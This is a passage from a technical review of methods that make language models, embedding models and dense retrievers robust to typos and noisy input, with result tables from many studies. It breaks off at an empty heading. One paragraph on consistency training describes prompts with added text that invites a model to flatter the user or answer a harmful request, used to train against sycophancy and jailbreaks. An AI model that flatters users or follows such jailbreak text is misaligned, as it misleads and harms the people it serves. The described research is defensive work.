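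Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the common curve. Their experiment shows that very different encoders can end up with nearly the same response to missing words, so the architecture matters little under this recipe. But all eight encoders were trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so the pairs could be as important as the contrastive objective. Training on the same pairs with a different loss would help separate the two.

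E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, also fits the conclusion badly because it does not follow the common curve. Tao and colleagues explain this by grouping it with models that were never trained on the sentence-level objective, yet they also list its training as contrastive. Unlike the nine finished models and the eight encoders, E5-Mistral is built on a next-word model, so the architecture may matter after all.

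The high decay rates before training also need careful interpretation. Encoders without sentence-level training often judge similarity poorly even on clean text, and *k* measures loss relative to that clean score. A high *k* can therefore reflect only a small absolute drop.

For replaced characters, the models converged only partly. The remaining difference, 13.0%, was about as large as the difference for deleted words before any contrastive training. Tao and colleagues again attribute this to the tokenizers. The training pairs may also be a reason, because the models learned from them to handle different wording but not different spelling.

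### Adding typos to the pairs

Tao and colleagues also trained two BERT models with the same contrastive loss, changing only the positive pairs. For one model, they replaced half of the pairs with pairs made of a clean text and a copy containing character noise. With 10% of characters replaced, this model kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other, and its *k* was 6.2 rather than 8.4. It did slightly worse on clean text, and the benefit was limited to character noise. Training with a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered *k* slightly further, to 5.8, and kept the model's robustness to missing words.

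Since both models used the same loss, the gain must come from the pairs. Contrastive training makes a model robust to the kinds of differences that occur within its positive pairs, and entailment pairs contain few misspellings.

BERT had lost 48% of its score to character noise, and training on noisy pairs recovered only about a seventh of that loss. CANINE, which reads single characters, kept 70% of its score without any typos in its training pairs, so noisy pairs seem to make up for only part of the harm the tokenizer does to misspelled words.

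### CDAE and what its scores measure

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, combined negatives with reconstruction in a small network that sits on top of BERT. BERT stays frozen. The network compresses the average of its token vectors, *z*, from 768 numbers to a code of 128, and a decoder expands the code back into a vector *ẑ* with 768. If *z* comes from the clean sentence, *ẑ*ₙ from the noisy version and *ẑ*_c from the clean one, the loss is

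*L* = InfoNCE + (1/768)‖*ẑ*ₙ − *z*‖² + (1/768)‖*ẑ*_c − *z*‖².

InfoNCE acts on the codes in both directions, from clean to noisy and from noisy to clean, with a temperature of 0.07 and batches of 512. The other two terms train the network to recover the clean BERT vector from either version.

The noise affects only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). A program deletes these words or replaces them with synonyms or BERT's mask symbol. It altered 70% of content words in training and 10% to 90% in the test, which used 3,000 new sentences. The test measured the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy versions of each sentence, and how often the clean sentence nearest to a noisy one was its original. The table compares CDAE with the entailment-trained version of SimCSE when 90% of content words were altered.

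| Content words | Cosine, CDAE | Cosine, SimCSE | Original found, CDAE | Original found, SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.71 | 66% | 16% |
| Deleted | 0.73 | 0.67 | 47% | 13% |
| Replaced with synonyms | 0.85 | 0.81 | 91% | 84% |

CDAE's results hardly varied across six training runs with different random starting values. Its advantage appears mainly under heavy noise. At the lowest noise levels, all the models had similar cosines, and SimCSE's were slightly higher when 10% or 20% of the content words were masked.

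CDAE was trained on all three kinds of alteration, unlike the models it was compared with. A better test would leave one kind out of training, or use typos, which the study doesn't include. Typos are also more realistic than mask symbols, which users don't type.

Cosine similarities from different models are also hard to compare, which is why Heydari and colleagues added the retrieval test. The test rules out collapse, since a model that gave every text the same vector would find the original once in 3,000 tries.

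But a model can find the original sentence without representing its meaning. Without its content words, "A man in a red shirt plays the guitar on a stage" becomes "A in a the on a". A model can match this to the original only by its function words, their order and the length of the sentence, which have little to do with meaning. Sentence-BERT, an earlier embedding model, had the lowest similarity between clean and corrupted versions under heavy deletion, at 0.26, which may be the better response for a model meant to represent meaning.

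CDAE's codes are clearly more stable under the kinds of noise it trained on, but Heydari and colleagues didn't test whether the codes improve accuracy on any task. They also didn't test how much each part of the loss contributes.

### Aligning hidden states in large language models

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes consistency methods by three choices: how to alter the input, which part of the model to compare and how to measure the difference. For models that generate text, the standard methods compare the output probabilities for clean and altered input, according to *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026). A few studies have aligned the hidden states instead.

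*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model, with the usual next-word loss plus a contrastive term on the last token's hidden state. Each positive pair had the same question with two differently worded instructions. The negatives had the same instruction but a different question and answer. Negatives from other tasks were too easy to tell apart, because the model already represented different tasks differently.

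The researchers tested the model on ten sets of classification questions with instructions that were not in its training data. For comparison, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the same data without the contrastive term. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Instruction | Without contrastive term | With contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Characters altered | 65.6 | 69.4 |
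| Words replaced | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random string added | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 |

With the contrastive term, altered characters lowered performance by 1.7 points instead of 3.6, although the training pairs contained only paraphrases and no typos. This fits the eight-encoder experiment, where training on clean pairs with different wording made models more robust to missing words.

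This is some of the better evidence that alignment improves answers, because the two models differ only in the loss. Yan and colleagues also varied the maximum weight of the contrastive term, and accuracy rose with the weight up to a point, then fell sharply. However, the term also pushes apart questions with different answers, which could improve accuracy by itself and may be why the score on clean instructions rose. A plot of the hidden states showed clean and altered instructions closer together, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this closeness from the effect of pushing those questions apart.

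In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 without negative examples, minimizing the cosine distance between the middle-layer states of clean and altered instructions. Nothing in this loss prevents collapse, but the models evidently didn't collapse, since their accuracy on clean instructions hardly changed. For the test, a program searched for the most harmful edits. Altered characters lowered accuracy by 7.7% on average in the original models and 5.3% in the aligned ones. For replaced words, the drop shrank from 17.4% to 11.3%.

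Asking the model to first correct the instruction worked better than alignment for altered characters, cutting the loss to 1.6%, but slightly worse for replaced words, where the loss was 13.0%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that alignment is better suited to changes that do more to alter an instruction's meaning. It may also be easier for a model to write out a corrected word than to change how it represents every possible misspelling.

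A stricter method aligns every layer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the altered prompt is a clean prompt with added text that invites the model to flatter the user or to answer a harmful request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the loss as

*L* = (*α*/*N*) Σₗ MSE(*h*ₗ(clean), *h*ₗ(altered)),

where *N* is the number of layers, MSE is the mean squared difference and *α* is a small scaling constant. The clean states are fixed targets, as in the teacher–student method.

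In early experiments, training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge, while training only on the ending that both prompts share was more stable. A version for typos would face a similar problem and could compare only the correctly spelled words, as Kojima and colleagues did with next-word probabilities. These prompts add text but leave the original question intact, so success on them is only weak evidence that the method would work for misspelled words.

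### The cost of too much invariance

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows that complete invariance to typos can force different words to share a representation. Adding a letter to "at" gives "aut", and so does dropping one from "aunt". If a model must represent every word exactly like all its one-letter typos, "at" and "aunt" must both match "aut", and therefore each other. "At" and "abet" also share the typo "aet", and "abet" and "about" share "abot", so "at" and "about" must match too, although they have no typo in common.

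Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability and fidelity. They balance them by grouping words so that frequent ones stay apart, even if a few rare words lose some protection. With BERT, their best system averaged 71.3% accuracy across six tasks against the worst combination of typos, with up to one typo in every word. Ordinary noise augmentation averaged only 12.2%, even though it faced a weaker attack.

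Their encodings treat each word separately, but a language model can use context to distinguish words such as "form" and "from", as BERT usually did in Sperduti and Moreo's test. The conflict remains when the corrupted text is also plausible, as when "14 apples" becomes "41 apples".

In that case, the amount of noise in training matters. With a fixed teacher *f* and a squared-error loss, the best possible output for a text *s* is the average of the teacher's vectors for everything the writer might have meant:

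*g*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *s*) *f*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the possible clean texts *x*. If 2% of the training examples of "41 apples" are damaged copies of "14 apples", the best vector stays very close to that of "41 apples". If half of them are, it lies midway between the two, and the model can no longer tell which number it read. Training with far more noise than the model will meet in use can therefore make it ignore real differences.

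A model that had become too invariant would confuse sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. Researchers can check for this by including small edits that change the meaning. Nishimwe and colleagues used xSIM++, in which a model has to find the matching sentence among near-copies with a different number, a different name or a reversed cause.

Sometimes errors remove the information needed to align a corrupted text with its clean version. Zhu and colleagues found that restoring the clean tokens fully restores accuracy, which is expected because it restores the clean text. But they conclude that, for the errors behind most failures, a program could not work out the original from the corrupted text. If they are right, no training objective can reliably give such texts the representation of the right original.

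The clean version isn't always the best target, either. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's next-word probabilities. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) reports that perturbing both models' input early in training helped the student, while perturbing only the student's input gave about a third of the benefit. The method was meant to improve learning from ordinary text, not tolerance of typos. Still, a teacher can pass on how uncertain corruption makes the next word only if it reads the same corrupted input as the student.

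Complete invariance would also remove any sign of an error from the hidden states, and that sign can be useful. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* covers typos inside Korean characters, which often produce another valid character with a different meaning. A simple probe on the hidden states of four models detected kinds of typo it had not trained on, with an average AUC of 0.91 to 0.94. The typos shifted the states in a similar direction whether or not the model answered correctly, so the probe wasn't just detecting wrong answers. The researchers used it to switch on step-by-step reasoning only for prompts that seemed to contain typos, which kept much of the accuracy gain with a fraction of the computation.

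## Search and embedding models facing misspelled queries

Search directly tests methods that bring the representations of clean and corrupted text closer together. When a model generates text, its later layers can sometimes compensate for a typo, but in embedding-based search the query's vector is the model's final output, and no later step corrects it.

### How a typo changes a ranking

In dense retrieval, a model encodes every passage in a collection as one vector ahead of time. When a query arrives, the model encodes it too, and the search engine ranks the passages by the dot product *s*(*q*, *p*) = *q* · *p*. Training usually uses a contrastive loss, with a query and a relevant passage as the positive pair.

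Suppose a user types "studebt visa" instead of "student visa". In this invented example, the vectors have only two entries, and the typo moves the query's vector from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.8).

| Passage | Vector | Score for "student visa" | Score for "studebt visa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas for students | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Visas for tourists | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Running a stud farm | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.49 | 0.85 |

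The right passage drops from first to last, although the two query vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.83. If the typo had turned the vector by the same angle in the opposite direction, the right passage would have stayed first. The harm therefore depends on both how far the query moves and which other passages are nearby.

The usual metric is MRR@10. Each query is scored as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and these scores are averaged and, here, multiplied by 100. In the example, MRR@10 falls from 100 to 33.

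Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, tested misspelled queries on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from Bing users. Adding one artificial typo to each query cut the score of a BERT-based dense retriever from 29.6 to 14.1. Keyword search fell from 18.7 to 12.0, so the dense retriever's lead shrank from 10.9 points to 2.1.

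*CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) traced much of dense retrievers' trouble with typos to the tokenizer. Queries averaged seven tokens, and a single typo changed two or three tokens in about three quarters of them. The more tokens changed, the less similar the vectors of the misspelled and correct queries were, and the worse the ranking became.

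### Training on misspelled queries

The simplest remedy is noise augmentation. For each training query, Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 method flips a coin and, on tails, inserts a typo. The loss for a query, a relevant passage *p*⁺ and an irrelevant one *p*⁻ is a hinge loss,

*L* = max(0, *m* − *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) + *s*(*q*, *p*⁻)),

which is zero once the relevant passage leads by a margin *m*. The score on misspelled queries rose from 14.1 to 21.9, and the score on clean ones hardly changed (29.6 and 30.0). One real typo in the data shows the limits of this. For "sydeny climate", the original retriever didn't find the relevant passage in its top 1,000 results. The retrained one ranked it 127th, which is still far too low for most users to find it.

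Augmentation never tells the model that a misspelled query and its clean version belong together. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, added that information with a second contrastive loss. Their full loss is the weighted sum

*L* = *w*₁*L*(*q*, *p*⁺) + *w*₂*L*(*q*, *q̃*) + *w*₃*L*(*q̃*, *p*⁺),

where *q̃* is the misspelled query. The first term matches clean queries to passages, the second matches clean queries to their misspelled versions, and the third matches misspelled queries to passages. They tested the parts separately on MS MARCO, giving each word a 20% chance of an error.

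| Training | Clean queries | Misspelled queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 28.1 | 15.1 |
| With query matching | 29.0 | 19.4 |
| With augmentation | 28.3 | 22.0 |
| With both | 29.1 | 22.8 |

Query matching alone recovered about a third of the loss, even though training never paired a misspelled query with a passage. This is good evidence that moving the vectors closer together improves retrieval, as expected when the vector is the model's output. But augmentation, which trains the model directly on retrieval, helped more, and adding query matching to it gained less than a point. Part of that gain may come from extra training, since the combined method uses both versions of every query and augmentation alone uses one.

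The combined model did better on misspelled queries than the original retriever did on the same queries with the misspelled words deleted, so it hadn't simply learned to skip those words. Its advantage was largest when the misspelled word was important. Typos in the phrases that identify a passage, usually names, still lowered its score to 17.6.

Self-teaching, from Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 paper, compares rankings instead of vectors. It turns the scores of a set of passages into probabilities *P*(*p* | *q*) that add up to 1, and minimizes

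*L* = −log *P*(*p*⁺ | *q*) + Σ *P*(*p* | *q̃*) log [*P*(*p* | *q̃*) / *P*(*p* | *q*)].

The first term trains the model to rank passages for the clean query. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both versions of the query give the passages the same probabilities. In the visa example, the right passage has a probability of 40% with the clean query and 31% with the misspelled one, and the divergence is 0.025. The clean query's probabilities are a fixed target at each step, so training moves the misspelled query's probabilities towards them. This resembles distribution matching, with passages in place of next words, except that the teacher is the model being trained.

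Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, extended self-teaching in two ways. They used 40 misspellings of each query instead of one, and they also trained the model in the opposite direction, to pick the right query for a passage. The loss of this "dual self-teaching" is

*L* = (1 − *β*)[(1 − *γ*)CE_P + *γ*CE_Q] + *β*[(1 − *σ*)KL_P + *σ*KL_Q],

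where CE is the loss for picking the right match, KL is the divergence between clean and misspelled versions, P means choosing among passages and Q among queries. *β*, *γ* and *σ* are weights. Choosing among queries pushes different queries apart, so a misspelled one is less likely to land next to the wrong neighbour.

They retrained the earlier methods with the same settings, which makes their results the fairest comparison. They used both BERT and CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from its letters. The last two columns use DL-typo, a set of 60 real misspelled queries that Zhuang and Zuccon compiled from an old AOL search log. The score for DL-typo is nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top and has a maximum of 100.

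| Training | BERT, artificial typos | CharacterBERT, artificial typos | BERT, real typos | CharacterBERT, real typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 14.3 | 16.2 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Augmentation | 22.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
| Augmentation and query matching | 23.4 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Self-teaching | 23.7 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| Dual self-teaching | 26.0 | 28.8 | 43.2 | 52.9 |

Scores on clean MS MARCO queries stayed between 32 and 34 throughout. Augmentation produced most of the gain. For BERT, the next two methods added nothing on real typos, although 60 queries are too few to detect small differences. Dual self-teaching scored highest in every column. With 40 misspellings but no training in the opposite direction, BERT scored 24.9 on artificial typos, so about half of dual self-teaching's advantage over self-teaching there came from the larger number of misspellings.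 *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) applies a similar idea to the contrastive loss, using several misspellings of a query as positives at once.

### Reading letters and comparing spellings

CharacterBERT raised the score on artificial typos by only about two points when trained on clean queries, and by three or four when trained with augmentation or self-teaching. An encoder that reads letters still has to learn which spelling differences to ignore, and it can learn this from misspelled training queries. CharacterBERT with self-teaching was the leading dense retrieval method for typos in 2022, according to *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022).

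Lexical attention bias (LEA), which Almagro and colleagues proposed in 2023, also changes the architecture. When a model processes two texts together, LEA increases the attention between words with similar spellings. "Studebt" in a query can then attend strongly to "student" in a passage even if their vectors differ. LEA suits re-rankers, which process the query together with each of the top results and reorder them. It doesn't suit the first stage of dense retrieval, where the model encodes passages before any query arrives.

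Augmentation also helps re-rankers. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 tests, typos lowered a BERT re-ranker's score from 37.9 to 25.0 without augmentation and to 28.9 with it. Part of the loss comes from the first stage, since a re-ranker can't restore a passage that the retriever missed.

### Typos in pretraining, in retrieval training or in both

All the training methods described so far add noise while the model learns to search. *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToRoDer, which adds noise earlier, while continuing BERT's pretraining on the MS MARCO passages with two networks.

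The first network, the encoder, reads a passage in which about 30% of the words are hidden and another 30% contain typos, and produces one vector for the whole passage. The second, a decoder with only two layers, receives that vector and the same passage with both the hidden and the misspelled words masked, and predicts the original words. The total loss is *L* = *L*_encoder + *L*_decoder, where each part is the average of −log *P*(original word) over the masked positions. The decoder is too weak to predict the masked 60% of the passage from the remaining words alone, so the encoder has to store the passage's content in the vector, including the correct forms of words that it read only as typos. The vector is therefore called the "bottleneck" between the networks. After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder and trained the encoder for search.

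They also trained versions with typos in only one of the two stages. Retrieval training with typos used self-teaching.

| Typos in continued pretraining | Typos in retrieval training | Clean queries | Misspelled queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 37.8 | 19.8 |
| No | Yes | 37.4 | 27.4 |
| Yes | No | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 37.7 | 35.1 |

Typos in pretraining added 13.2 points and typos in retrieval training added 7.6. Using both worked best, adding 15.3 points, though their gains overlapped a good deal. After two more stages of retrieval training, ToRoDer scored 38.3 on misspelled queries and 40.8 on clean ones, so it kept 94% of its clean-query score.

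The bottleneck contributed little to this gain. Ordinary masked-word pretraining reached 31.7 without a decoder when the model also had to restore misspelled words, while the bottleneck without typos did not help with misspelled queries. The improvement seems to come from restoring the correct word. Typos in just 10% of words were enough to raise the score to 30.8. When more than 30% of words had typos, scores on clean queries began to fall.

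The comparison between stages isn't entirely fair because they used different amounts of noisy text. Based on the batch sizes and step counts that Zhuang and colleagues report, pretraining covered about 164 million passages, counting repeats, while the first stage of retrieval training covered about 1.5 million queries. Pretraining may have helped more because the model trained on over a hundred times as many noisy texts. But pretraining passages don't need labels, so access to more noisy text is also an advantage of adding noise early.

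The benefit carried over to real typos. The test set had about 32,000 queries from a commercial search engine, each with about six misspellings typed by users. ToRoDer was compared with CoCondenser, which also uses bottlenecked pretraining but without typos. After self-teaching on real misspellings, ToRoDer scored 77.5 on the misspelled queries and CoCondenser scored 65.6, though their scores on clean queries were almost equal (83.8 and 83.5). With artificial typos in retrieval training instead, the misspelled-query scores were 74.4 and 61.9, so real typos are somewhat better training material. The test may be easier than ordinary search because a spelling corrector produced the clean queries, which probably leaves out typos that no corrector could fix.

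### Correcting the query first

A search engine can instead correct the query and pass the result to an ordinary retriever. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's Bing spelling corrector and SimLM, a strong retriever with no special training for typos.

| System | Artificial typos (MRR@10) | Real typos (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 26.2 | 47.3 |
| ToRoDer | 38.3 | 59.8 |
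| Bing corrector, then CharacterBERT | 30.4 | 71.4 |
| Bing corrector, then SimLM | 38.4 | 65.9 |

ToRoDer matched the best pipeline on artificial typos but scored lower on real ones, probably in part because the Bing corrector learned from real users' errors. The scores on real typos also favour CharacterBERT, because human judges rated only passages that certain older systems, including CharacterBERT, had ranked in their top ten, and unrated passages count as irrelevant. Neither SimLM nor ToRoDer was in that group, so the six-point gap between them is more informative, but it wasn't statistically significant with 60 queries.

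Results depend heavily on the spelling corrector. Zhuang and Zuccon also tried pyspellchecker, a free rule-based program. Paired with CharacterBERT, it scored 23.4 on artificial typos, below self-teaching. It also lowered the score on clean queries from 32.7 to 27.9 by changing words that were already correct.

Self-teaching reduces performance on clean queries much less. On DL-typo, CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 1.6 points lower than plain BERT on the corrected queries and 19.0 points higher on the misspelled ones. Its average score is therefore higher when more than about 8% of queries contain typos.

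### Current embedding models and retrieval-augmented generation

Misspellings still hurt newer embedding models. Tao and colleagues tested nine, including the widely used E5, BGE and Nomic models, and all of them lost more than a third of their sentence similarity score when 10% of characters were replaced. A search test with noisy queries showed the same general pattern. Replacing 10% of characters is harsher than one typo per query, since it alters about three letters in a six-word query.

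Training on noisy text also still helps, improving accuracy under noise by up to 19% in the same experiments. But the nine models tested have at most 335 million parameters and build on the same generation of encoders as the older studies. Many newer embedding models build on large language models, which generally lose less accuracy to typos, so these embedding models may gain less from noisy training. None of these studies applies self-teaching or ToRoDer's pretraining to such a model. The methods from the older studies probably still help, but how much they would help the strongest current models is unknown.

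Typos also matter for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages found by a retriever. A typo can impair both the search and the language model's interpretation of the question. The language model may well interpret "studebt visa" correctly, but that helps little if the retriever has supplied passages about tourists instead of students.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured the first of these effects on Natural Questions, a set of Google users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. With clean questions, at least one of the top five passages contained the answer 67% of the time. With typos, the figure fell to 50%, and their combined training raised it to 62%. Without that training, a system that passed only the top five passages to a language model would therefore omit the answer for half of the misspelled questions. The share of wrong final answers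 could be smaller, because the model can sometimes answer without the right passage, or larger, because irrelevant passages can lead it to a wrong answer. The retrieval studies measure only the ranking, not the final answers.

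## Robustness methods applied at the task stage

Most developers start from a finished model and can't change how it was pretrained. When they fit it to a task, they can train it on corrupted examples, penalize it for changing its output when the input contains errors, or correct the text before passing it to the model. Training on corrupted examples has the most evidence behind it and usually helps, but the benefit depends on how closely the training errors resemble the ones users make.

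### Does one kind of noise prepare a model for another?

A program can generate random typos in any quantity, but training on them is useful only if it helps a model handle human errors. The first results were discouraging. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained systems to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. To imitate human errors, they substituted a recorded misspelling for every word that had one, which changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts. To imitate keyboard errors, they replaced one letter in every word with a character from a neighbouring key.

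One of their models represented each word as the average of its letters' vectors. These are its BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Human errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Keyboard and human errors | 31.3 | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on either keyboard errors or human errors hardly helped with the other kind, but training on a mixture helped with both. The German results were more erratic. After training on keyboard errors, the model scored only 8.8 on keyboard errors, but 22.4 when the training text also included scrambled words. This model represents a word by the average of its letters, which scrambling doesn't change, so the scrambled words were the same as clean ones. Training was probably unstable, so single scores deserve little weight.

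The model's built-in invariance to scrambling lowers its score on clean text. It scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French, whereas a model that read the letters in order scored 42.5 on clean French but only 1.7 when all the letters were shuffled.

Training on one kind of noise can help with a second kind even when training on the second doesn't help with the first. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained models to label the grammatical form of each English word. Noise lowered accuracy from about 95% to about 80%. Training on swapped letters raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on words with replaced letters. Training on replaced letters helped with swapped letters, scrambled words and replaced letters, perhaps because a replaced letter is lost completely and the model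 has to rely on the rest of the word and its context.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training a model on artificial typos could help it handle human ones. They also translated TED talks, using a model that computed each word's vector from its letters. In training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a deletion, an insertion, a replacement or a swap. They drew new errors on every pass through the data. The table shows BLEU scores for German with human errors.

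| Words with human errors | Clean training | Training with artificial typos |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest noise level, training with typos recovered 50% of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The benefit was small for lightly damaged text. In German, training with typos began to improve scores when roughly 2% of words contained errors, although differences this small could be due to chance.

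Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used. On the most heavily damaged German text, training on deletions alone raised the score from 12.5 to 17.4, while training on replacements alone lowered it to 12.0. These single-error runs altered 10% of the training words and the full mixture altered 40%, so the mixture's advantage may come partly from the larger amount of noise. But the amount can't explain why removing deletions from the mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points and removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3.

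The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions shift the remaining letters, which teaches the network to recognise letter patterns in unexpected places. This explanation applies to networks that take individual letters as input. In a subword model, any of the four errors can change how the tokenizer splits the word, so deletions may not be especially useful there.

Training with typos didn't consistently improve translation of Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts contain relatively few spelling errors and differ from standard text mainly in slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

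### Which kinds of noise help with each other

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, ran a wider test with BERT, a subword model. Their systems identify what a user wants (the intent) and which words give the details, such as a city or an artist (the slots). The misspelled test requests had human errors in 15% of their words, while the training typos came from a program that imitates keyboard errors.

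Misspellings hardly affected intent detection, because "book a flite" is still clearly a request for a flight, but they harmed slot filling more. The table shows slot F1 scores (out of 100) on ATIS, a collection of flight requests.

| Noise in training | Misspellings | Abbreviations | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 78.0 | 22.7 |
| Misspellings | 94.6 | 87.8 | 50.1 |
| Abbreviations | 90.0 | 90.8 | 36.2 |
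| All capitals | 88.4 | 81.1 | 94.9 |
| Synonyms | 87.7 | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Tuned mixture of all types | 95.0 | 92.0 | 94.9 |

Misspellings, abbreviations and capitals all make BERT's tokenizer split familiar words into unusual pieces. Training on one of these helped with the other two. Training on synonyms, which are usually ordinary words, helped much less with all three, but it did help with changes in wording, raising intent accuracy on paraphrased flight requests from 77.8% to 91.0%.

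After training on misspellings, the slot score on capitals more than doubled for the flight requests but stayed at about 5 for SNIPS, Sengupta and colleagues' second collection. Their claim that training on other kinds of noise doesn't help with capitals therefore holds for SNIPS but not for the flight requests.

The tuned mixture raised the average slot score on ATIS by 14.4 points, but about 70% of that gain came from capitals. The score on misspellings rose by 8.5 points. Training on misspellings alone achieved almost all of that improvement, so adding the other kinds of noise helps little if a developer is worried only about typos.

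### Fine-tuning newer language models

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on clean or partly corrupted examples of two tasks. They trained all the weights of the smaller model and used LoRA on the larger one, training only about 0.5% as many parameters. The table shows percent accuracy after clean and noisy training, by the share of test characters replaced.

| Model and task | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
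|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, news topics | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5 billion, film reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7 billion, news topics | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7 billion, film reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

The paper highlights gains of 5, 6 and 19 points for the larger model on film reviews and 13 points for the smaller model on news. For the other two combinations of model and dataset, noisy training lowered accuracy at every noise level up to 20%. Their accuracy on clean text also fell by 3 and 4 points, although the paper says it stayed within one point. The only noise level at which all four combinations improved was 30% of characters replaced, which damages about 83% of five-letter words. On these results, noisy fine-tuning is a good choice for very damaged text, but its benefit for ordinary typos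 is uncertain.

Adding noise to general instruction tuning made even less difference in one test. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports scores for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. After tuning on clean instructions, the model scored 80.6 on the original test and 44.6 when all the test instructions were perturbed, which left plenty of room for improvement. After tuning only on perturbed instructions, it scored 80.0 and 45.1. The scores on perturbed instructions varied by about one point between repeated tests, so the half-point gain is too small to count as an improvement.

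Other recent work is more positive. Garg and Beck cite evidence that training on perturbed text makes language models more robust, including two 2026 studies, one on mathematical reasoning (GSM-Noise) and one on programming tasks.

Pretraining may explain why the newer results are less consistent than the early ones. The early translation systems were trained only on clean, edited text, so adding artificial typos taught them something new. Qwen models were pretrained on a lot of web text, typos included, so fine-tuning them on random character noise may teach them little more and make the task harder to learn.

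### How much noise to use in training

In Heigold and colleagues' German tagging experiment, including some noise in training mattered more than matching the amount expected in use. They trained three models on text with 10%, 20% or 30% of the characters replaced, which they estimate means about one typo in every two words, one per word or two per word. The three models had similar accuracy on noisy text and lost almost nothing on clean text.

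Much heavier noise can do harm. Garg and Beck fine-tuned their small 10-layer model on number sequences in which they had replaced some numbers with zeros, but the model still had to predict the original numbers. They measured its tolerance as the corruption rate at which accuracy fell to 50%.

Fine-tuning on sequences with half of their numbers replaced raised that rate from 40% to 90%, while accuracy on clean sequences fell slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Replacing 70% of the numbers increased tolerance less and lowered clean accuracy to 92.2%. Replacing 90% lowered clean accuracy to 60.0%.

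The loss of accuracy on clean data may come more from the lack of clean examples than from the heavy noise. Each fine-tuning set had a single corruption rate, so at 90% only about 15 of the 150 numbers in each sequence remained, and no sequence was complete. Mixing in clean sequences would probably have prevented much of the damage, as clean documents seem to have done in Kojima and colleagues' continued pretraining. Models can also learn to ignore zeros more easily than typos, because zeros stand out from the other numbers much as a mask symbol does in a sentence.

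Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on corrupted questions and found no single best corruption rate, so a developer has to choose the rate by testing it on the task with both clean and noisy test sets. Training generally improved robustness, most clearly on reading comprehension and for misspelled, replaced or deleted words. It helped less with science and commonsense questions. Added irrelevant sentences did little harm even before training, so training had little to improve there.

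### What noisy fine-tuning does to hidden states

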